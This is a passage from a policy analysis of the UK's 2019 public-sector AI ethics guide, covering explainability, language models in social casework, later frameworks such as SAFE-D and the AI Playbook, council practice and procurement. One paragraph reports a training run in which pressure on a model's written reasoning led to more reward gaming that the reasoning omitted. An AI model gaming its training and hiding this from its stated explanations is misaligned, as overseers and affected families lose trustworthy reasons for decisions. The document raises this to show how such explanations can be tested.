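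The social worker also has to remember that past discrimination may have shaped the records, and weigh the child's safety against fair treatment of the parents. Leslie wants the screen to carry a disclaimer that the results come from data about a population and not from an understanding of this person's life. He also wants the screen to show the actual probabilities, because those of two families in risk category 9 may differ more than those of a family in category 1 and one in category 4.

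The example makes a strong case for the rule. SHAP might show that mental health records added 12 points to a score, but the social worker would still have to decide whether those records should count against the family. The choice of what to predict also needs explaining. People decide whether to remove a child, so a high score means that the authorities removed children from similar families in the past, not that this child is in danger.

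Leslie says that officials should treat the factors behind a result as reasons, not "causes". This is risky because the model gives weight to welfare records only on the grounds that they coincided with removals in the old data. A social worker who has to present this as a reason may supply an argument that was never in the model.

Leslie calls the social worker's burden "immense", but he doesn't say when it becomes too heavy for the council to use the system. The councils that considered such models in 2019 did so partly because they were short of social workers, so the staff who would have to do this translating had little time for it.

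### Could a council use a language model for casework?

Leslie firmly rules out using a model on social data if it is too complex for people to interpret and nobody can check its inferences for discrimination. He tells teams to choose a more transparent model instead. He had predictive models in mind, but public bodies can now use language models to summarise case files, draft letters and suggest what to do next.

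On a strict reading, the rule excludes all of this. A case file is full of social data, and a large language model processes it using billions of numerical parameters. A council has no practical way to trace how a foreign surname or a mention of depression affected the result. Leslie also wants officials to be able to show that the same input gives the same output, so that nobody faces special rules. A language model often chooses its words partly at random and may summarise the same file differently each time. The council can reduce this variation by fixing the settings, if its supplier allows it.

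The lenient reading starts from the rule's purpose, which is to confirm that a system does not discriminate. A team can collect evidence about that without following the model's calculations. It could take a thousand case files, change only the names and other signs of ethnicity, and compare the model's results. Leslie's general conditions for black boxes fit this reading. He classes random forests, which combine many decision trees, as black boxes, but he does not rule out the ones he mentions that triage licence applicants and emergency patients.

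The wording favours the strict reading, because Leslie refers to inferences that people cannot interpret, not just to unequal results. The swapped-name test is also weaker than it looks, since dialect, street or school can reveal as much as a name. But the strict reading would rule out even translating a claimant's letter, although a bilingual official could check the translation against the original in a few minutes.

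The strict reading makes sense where a model scores people or recommends action against them, and the lenient one where an official can easily check the output. Summaries are harder to place, because a social worker can tell what a summary left out only by reading the whole file, and one with time to do that has less need of the summary.

The Alan Turing Institute considers three uses of language models in its version of the guide for the Department for Business and Trade. It approves a chatbot that helps people find government publications, provided the chatbot translates only into languages in which it is at least 95% accurate. It allows staff to draft reports with a language model if they check everything. It advises against a model that would predict supply chain disruption and guide policymakers and investors, partly because nobody could fully audit its outputs or explain them well enough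 to the people they affect.

None of these uses involves a decision about an individual, so they don't settle the question of casework. Still, if opacity is a reason to reject a supply-chain forecast, it is at least as good a reason to reject a recommendation about a child. The institute also worried about accuracy. That concern is now dated because models have improved a great deal since 2023, but a more accurate model is not necessarily easier to audit.

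The same document applies Leslie's conditions for black-box systems to those that a department buys, and says that using them "may be ethically permissible". Its definition of a black box also includes systems whose suppliers refuse to disclose how they work. LIME and SHAP were designed to explain complex models and are of little help when a supplier withholds information, since neither can reveal what was in the training data. If a department accepts a system that fails the institute's procurement questions, a senior manager has to take responsibility for the decision.

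An official could also ask the language model for its reasons. The answer will probably read better than any built-in explanation from 2019, but it is another output of the model and may omit what really affected the result. In the small training run that Google examined, pressure on the written reasoning led to more gaming that the reasoning did not mention, which suggests that training can make such omissions more common.

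That run did not involve casework, so it can't show how often a model's explanations to a social worker would misstate the reasons for its output. But officials can test an explanation. If the model's explanation for marking a case as urgent is missed appointments, they can delete the appointments from a copy of the file and run the model again. If the case is still marked urgent, the explanation was at best incomplete, and the official should not give it to the family as the reason for the decision.

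## How the guide has been used and revised in UK government

In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics in public office, complained that public bodies had three sets of AI principles and might not know which to follow. The three were Leslie's values and principles, an international list from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the government's Data Ethics Framework. The committee wanted the government to explain the standing of each set, make the guidance easier to use, and require public bodies to carry out and publish impact assessments.

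In the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life’s 2020 Report* (2021), ministers agreed that the number of principles might confuse people, and said they had set up a web page listing the main guidance. They gave no clear answer on compulsory assessments, but pointed to the questions in the Data Ethics Framework, on which teams score themselves, and to a national AI strategy that was still to come.

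Meanwhile, Leslie had co-written *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), which the Alan Turing Institute produced with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. It expands the 2019 guide's advice on transparency and distinguishes six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. A responsibility explanation covers who built and runs the system and whom to contact for a human review. That would help the honest claimant flagged by the benefits department's fraud screen, because the 2019 guide didn't tell teams to offer her a review.

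A larger revision followed the UK government's 2021 *National AI Strategy*, which mandated an expanded version of the guidance, according to the Ministry of Justice. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute updated the text between 2021 and 2023, and in December 2023 the institute began publishing it as eight workbooks. Each covers one component of the governance framework, uses case studies from one sector, and explains how to run a workshop with colleagues. The institute calls them "living documents" and asks readers for feedback.

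The workbooks are better than the 2019 text at showing a team what to do in practice. But the committee had asked for guidance that was easier to use, and eight workbooks are an odd response to that. A project manager who can spend a week on them will learn a lot, but the original may be better for someone who has only an afternoon.

The Ministry of Justice, where the Turing's researchers had done their first interviews, published its own framework with the institute in June 2025. The framework divides a project into design, development and deployment, and each phase has a booklet of activities. During design, for example, the team holds a workshop to identify the relevant principles, and before launch it holds another to check that it has acted on them. The ministry says that frontline staff and managers helped shape the framework, but again it doesn't mention prisoners or defendants.

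### From FAST to SAFE-D

The ministry's framework replaces the FAST principles with SAFE-D, which stands for sustainability, accountability, fairness, explainability and data responsibility. The Alan Turing Institute's *SAFE-D Principles* (2025) divides each principle into attributes, most of which come from the 2019 guide. The main difference is which principle each attribute falls under.

| Topic | FAST (2019) | SAFE-D (2025) |
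|---|---|---|
| Quality and age of the data | Fairness | Data responsibility |
| Training officials to use the output | Fairness | Explainability |
| Explaining a result | Transparency | Explainability |
| Showing how the team worked | Transparency and accountability | Accountability |
| Accuracy, security and reliability | Sustainability | Sustainability |

Moving data out of the fairness principle reflects the fact that bad data can do harm without discriminating. If a prison changes its regime, a model trained on older records may be equally wrong about every prisoner there. Leslie already asked for recent and accurate data in the 2019 guide, but a team that found this requirement under fairness might have checked only for differences between groups.

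SAFE-D drops the principle of transparency, which had covered both explanation and justification. It makes explanation a separate principle and moves most of the justification to accountability. This division is tidier, but it reduces the duty to justify outcomes to half a sentence in the definition of auditability.

The Turing's workbooks use a longer list, SSAFE-D, in which the extra S makes safety a separate principle. This is a sensible correction, since few people would look for advice on cyberattacks under "sustainability". The ministry published its list later but still keeps safety under sustainability, so the lists did not improve steadily over time. The ministry also says that the work begun in 2018 produced the SAFE-D principles, although the guide that came out of that work contains FAST. It seems to have applied the newer name to the older work.

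None of these changes makes the principles more binding. The institute describes SAFE-D as "principles rather than rules" and says they do not restrict a team's choices. Leslie's firm rule against using uninterpretable models on social data has become advice that more interpretable models "may be necessary". The institute also tells teams to rank the principles by how well they align with the project's goals. This is risky, since a team could rank fairness low because it conflicts with those goals.

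### Where the guide stands now

The government has neither withdrawn the guide nor kept it up to date. In October 2025, the GOV.UK page for *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector*, which contains the official summary of Leslie's text, had no withdrawal notice. Officials last updated the page on 18 October 2019, when they added a case study. By contrast, the government withdrew the Cabinet Office's January 2024 *Generative AI Framework for HMG* and told readers that the AI Playbook had superseded it.

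That document, the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (UK government, 2025), still describes Leslie's work as "the UK's national public sector AI ethics and safety guidance" and recommends the process-based governance framework for documenting a project. But this endorsement is one item in a list of further resources on transparency, and the Playbook is now the main guidance. The UK government's collection page from the same month, *Artificial intelligence resources for the public sector*, features the Playbook but omits the 2019 guide.

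The Playbook has ten principles. Officials should know what AI is and what its limits are, use it lawfully and ethically, use it securely, and keep meaningful human control. They should manage the whole life cycle, choose the right tool, be open and collaborative, and involve commercial colleagues from the start. They should also have the right skills, and follow their own organisation's policies with proper assurance in place. Much of this concerns running technology competently, so the list doesn't replace Leslie's four values for judging whether a project is acceptable.

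The Playbook's chapter on ethics is closer to the guide. It repeats Leslie's division of accountability into answerability and auditability, and adds liability. It also fills the biggest gap in his account by requiring public bodies to provide clear ways for people to challenge decisions made by AI systems. If the possible harm is too great, public bodies "must consider terminating the project", but they are not required to terminate it.

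Parts of the Playbook are already out of date. Its statement that AI systems "lack reasoning" was doubtful in February 2025 and is plainly wrong now. Its account of Article 22, the rule on fully automated decisions, predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so teams should get legal advice before relying on it.

Another document has since taken over more of the guide's role. According to UKAuthority's *GDS to update Data Ethics Framework* (2025), the Government Digital Service had found that people struggled with the volume and variety of guidance and the lack of clear signposting. The standards committee had made much the same complaint five years earlier. The service responded with the UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025), which has seven principles: transparency, accountability, fairness, privacy, safety, societal impact and environmental sustainability. This framework,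 too, treats safety as a separate principle, and it returns to the usual environmental meaning of sustainability.

The new framework keeps some of Leslie's methods, including the process log and the dataset factsheet. It is also more realistic about language models, warning that SHAP and LIME may not work on them. Its advice on fairness is less reassuring, because it suggests that equal error rates between groups may be the most relevant measure for a system that flags fraudulent claims. The invented fraud screen had equal error rates, but half of its flags in one group were wrong.

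The newest guidance is *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), which the Department for Education issued jointly with the Department of Health and Social Care on 20 November. It is non-statutory, is mainly for councils, and comes with a quick guide for practitioners. The departments describe it as a foundation for later resources. Its short introduction doesn't mention Leslie's guide, but introductions of that length seldom list their influences, so the omission is only weak evidence that the guide had no influence.

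### Recommended, followed, effective

Several public sector sources recommend the guide. The 2020 edition of the Government Digital Service's *Data Ethics Framework* sent readers to it for more on fairness, though it credited the guide to two government bodies and left out the Turing. Defra, the environment department, lists it in its *Useful Links*. *Responsible design of public sector AI systems* (James, 2024), posted on a site where public servants share resources, advised colleagues to consult it when designing a system. Leslie has said that the guidance is widely used, as reported in UKAuthority's *Turing Institute produces public sector tools for ethical AI*. However, a team can link to or cite the guide without following any of its advice.

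There is much less evidence that teams carry out the steps. The best example comes from the Ministry of Justice, which has begun testing its framework on several projects, including the Violence in Prisons Estimator. This tool estimates how many violent incidents each person in custody is at risk of being involved in over the next year. Will Miller, the lead data scientist for prison safety, says that his colleagues completed and documented their reviews, and that this helped them reassure their partners and plan how to monitor the tool.

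That is real use by a team with a high-stakes system, but the account comes from someone who works on the tool and appears in the ministry's own launch announcement. The ministry doesn't say what the reviews found or whether the team changed anything as a result. It doesn't say, for example, whether the reviewers asked if some prisons record violence more thoroughly than others. More thorough recording could raise the estimates for the people held there.

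None of the government and Turing documents discussed here contains a completed Stakeholder Impact Assessment or Fairness Position Statement. Departments may have completed some without publishing them, but this would not meet Leslie's standard, because he wanted teams to publish both.

These documents offer no evidence on whether the framework improves decisions. A department could test this by comparing similar projects with and without the framework, counting wrong flags, successful complaints and abandoned projects. The comparison would be hard to do well because careful teams are probably more likely to adopt the framework. Public bodies also tend to measure things other than the quality of decisions. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports on an Ada Lovelace Institute study based on interviews with 39 social workers in 17 councils. The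 study found that assessments of AI transcription tools prioritised efficiency over outcomes for people.

### What councils are dealing with

*Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent picture of how councils put responsible AI into practice, though it does not test Leslie's guide. Between June and August 2025, the researchers interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from the third sector online, for 30 to 45 minutes each, and compared the interviews with policy documents. Their case study was support for children with special educational needs and disabilities, where the law requires councils to consider each child individually.

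They found five connected problems, starting with staff who secretly use public chatbots. Interviewees described council workers pasting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT, and one said that more than a thousand users a month at their council were visiting the site. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a guide like Leslie's, because his process begins when a team plans a project. A social worker who opens a chatbot in a browser has no project team or alpha phase, and nobody will write an impact assessment if the council doesn't know the chatbot is being used.

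The second problem is that councils depend on a few large suppliers, who may be slow to make the changes they ask for. The third is a lack of training. One interviewee described their council's AI policy as "long winded", full of jargon and "buried somewhere". The fourth problem is that councils have no standard way of measuring what AI does for them. They count hours saved, but rarely discuss error rates, appeals or differences between groups, which a team would need to know to complete Leslie's later assessments.

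The last problem is that people stop checking AI output. Leslie called this decision-automation bias in 2019, and the description still applies. In one case, a social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary was completely different from the original. She noticed because she read it, and according to the interviewee who told the story, the person might otherwise have received the wrong care plan. The case also shows how much human checking depends on an individual having time to read.

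Some interviewees thought that delay in adopting AI was the greater danger, because staff turn to unofficial tools when their employer offers nothing safe. One pointed out that a council can monitor an AI tool for bias but cannot see a person's biases directly. Others feared that children's support plans would all start to look the same.

Lyu and colleagues present their findings as illustrative, which is right for a small sample recruited through professional networks. They defer research with the people who use these services, so they report parents' fears only second-hand. They also cite the Local Government Association for the figure that 95% of councils are using or exploring generative AI, but later write that 95% of local staff are using AI. The second claim is very different from the first and should not be quoted.

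### Should any of this be compulsory?

The guide is voluntary, which critics of voluntary guidance see as its main failing. A careless team can skip the work that a careful team would do anyway, and the people affected may never find out. The standards committee had asked for compulsory, published assessments for similar reasons, but no later version of the guide introduces them.

Defenders can reasonably reply that flexibility suits a field in which a spam filter and a child protection model both count as AI, and that a compulsory form might do little good in a council with nobody qualified to fill it in. Some of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed thought councils needed more capacity before the government imposed stricter rules.

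The other reply is that the law already binds public bodies. Under data protection law, a public body must complete a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk, such as extensive profiling that leads to significant decisions. If it cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the ICO before it starts. Equality law also applies. Central government departments and some of their agencies must also publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions.

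This reply is strong on privacy and discrimination, where regulators and courts enforce the law, but weaker on the rest of what Leslie covers. A data protection assessment doesn't have to cover whether a system will erode contact between a family and its social worker. Although that assessment is compulsory, the UK government treats publishing it as good practice rather than a duty. The assessment that teams are supposed to publish is voluntary. The duty to publish records of algorithmic tools doesn't extend to councils, although they run children's services. A modest reform would be to require a short published assessment for any system that scores or flags individuals, but not for tools such as spam filters.

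### Buying instead of building

The other serious objection is that Leslie wrote for teams that train their own models, while many public bodies now buy theirs. A buyer can't choose the training data and may not have access to the records that a process log should contain. The Ministry of Justice's framework doesn't yet solve this, but the ministry says it will look at adapting its tools for procurement, among other areas.

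The government's December 2025 framework adds to the Turing's questions for vendors with a long list of others to ask before signing a contract. They include what data the supplier used, how the system performs for different groups and, for a language model, how often it produces made-up information. Under the framework, the buyer should update the answers after any significant change, such as a new version of the model.

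Under the framework, buyers should also write responsibilities into the contract, including liability for discriminatory results, misuse of data and poor security. They can add financial penalties and ask the supplier to carry insurance. However, the public body remains responsible for the decisions. If a department buys fraud-detection software that wrongly flags a claimant, the department itself must answer to her.

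These terms are a good solution for a buyer that can insist on them. A large department may be able to, but a small council choosing between two or three specialist suppliers probably can't. One official interviewed by Lyu and colleagues described councils as "at the mercy of vendors". The Crown Commercial Service, which negotiates deals for the whole public sector, could help by negotiating disclosure and liability terms once, on behalf of every council. In September 2020 it launched a marketplace for AI and set a baseline ethical standard for suppliers who wanted to join. The Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* included a plan to update the Playbook's buying advice with the government's commercial specialists in April 2026. But contracts don't cover systems that a council hasn't bought, such as a chatbot that a social worker uses in a browser.
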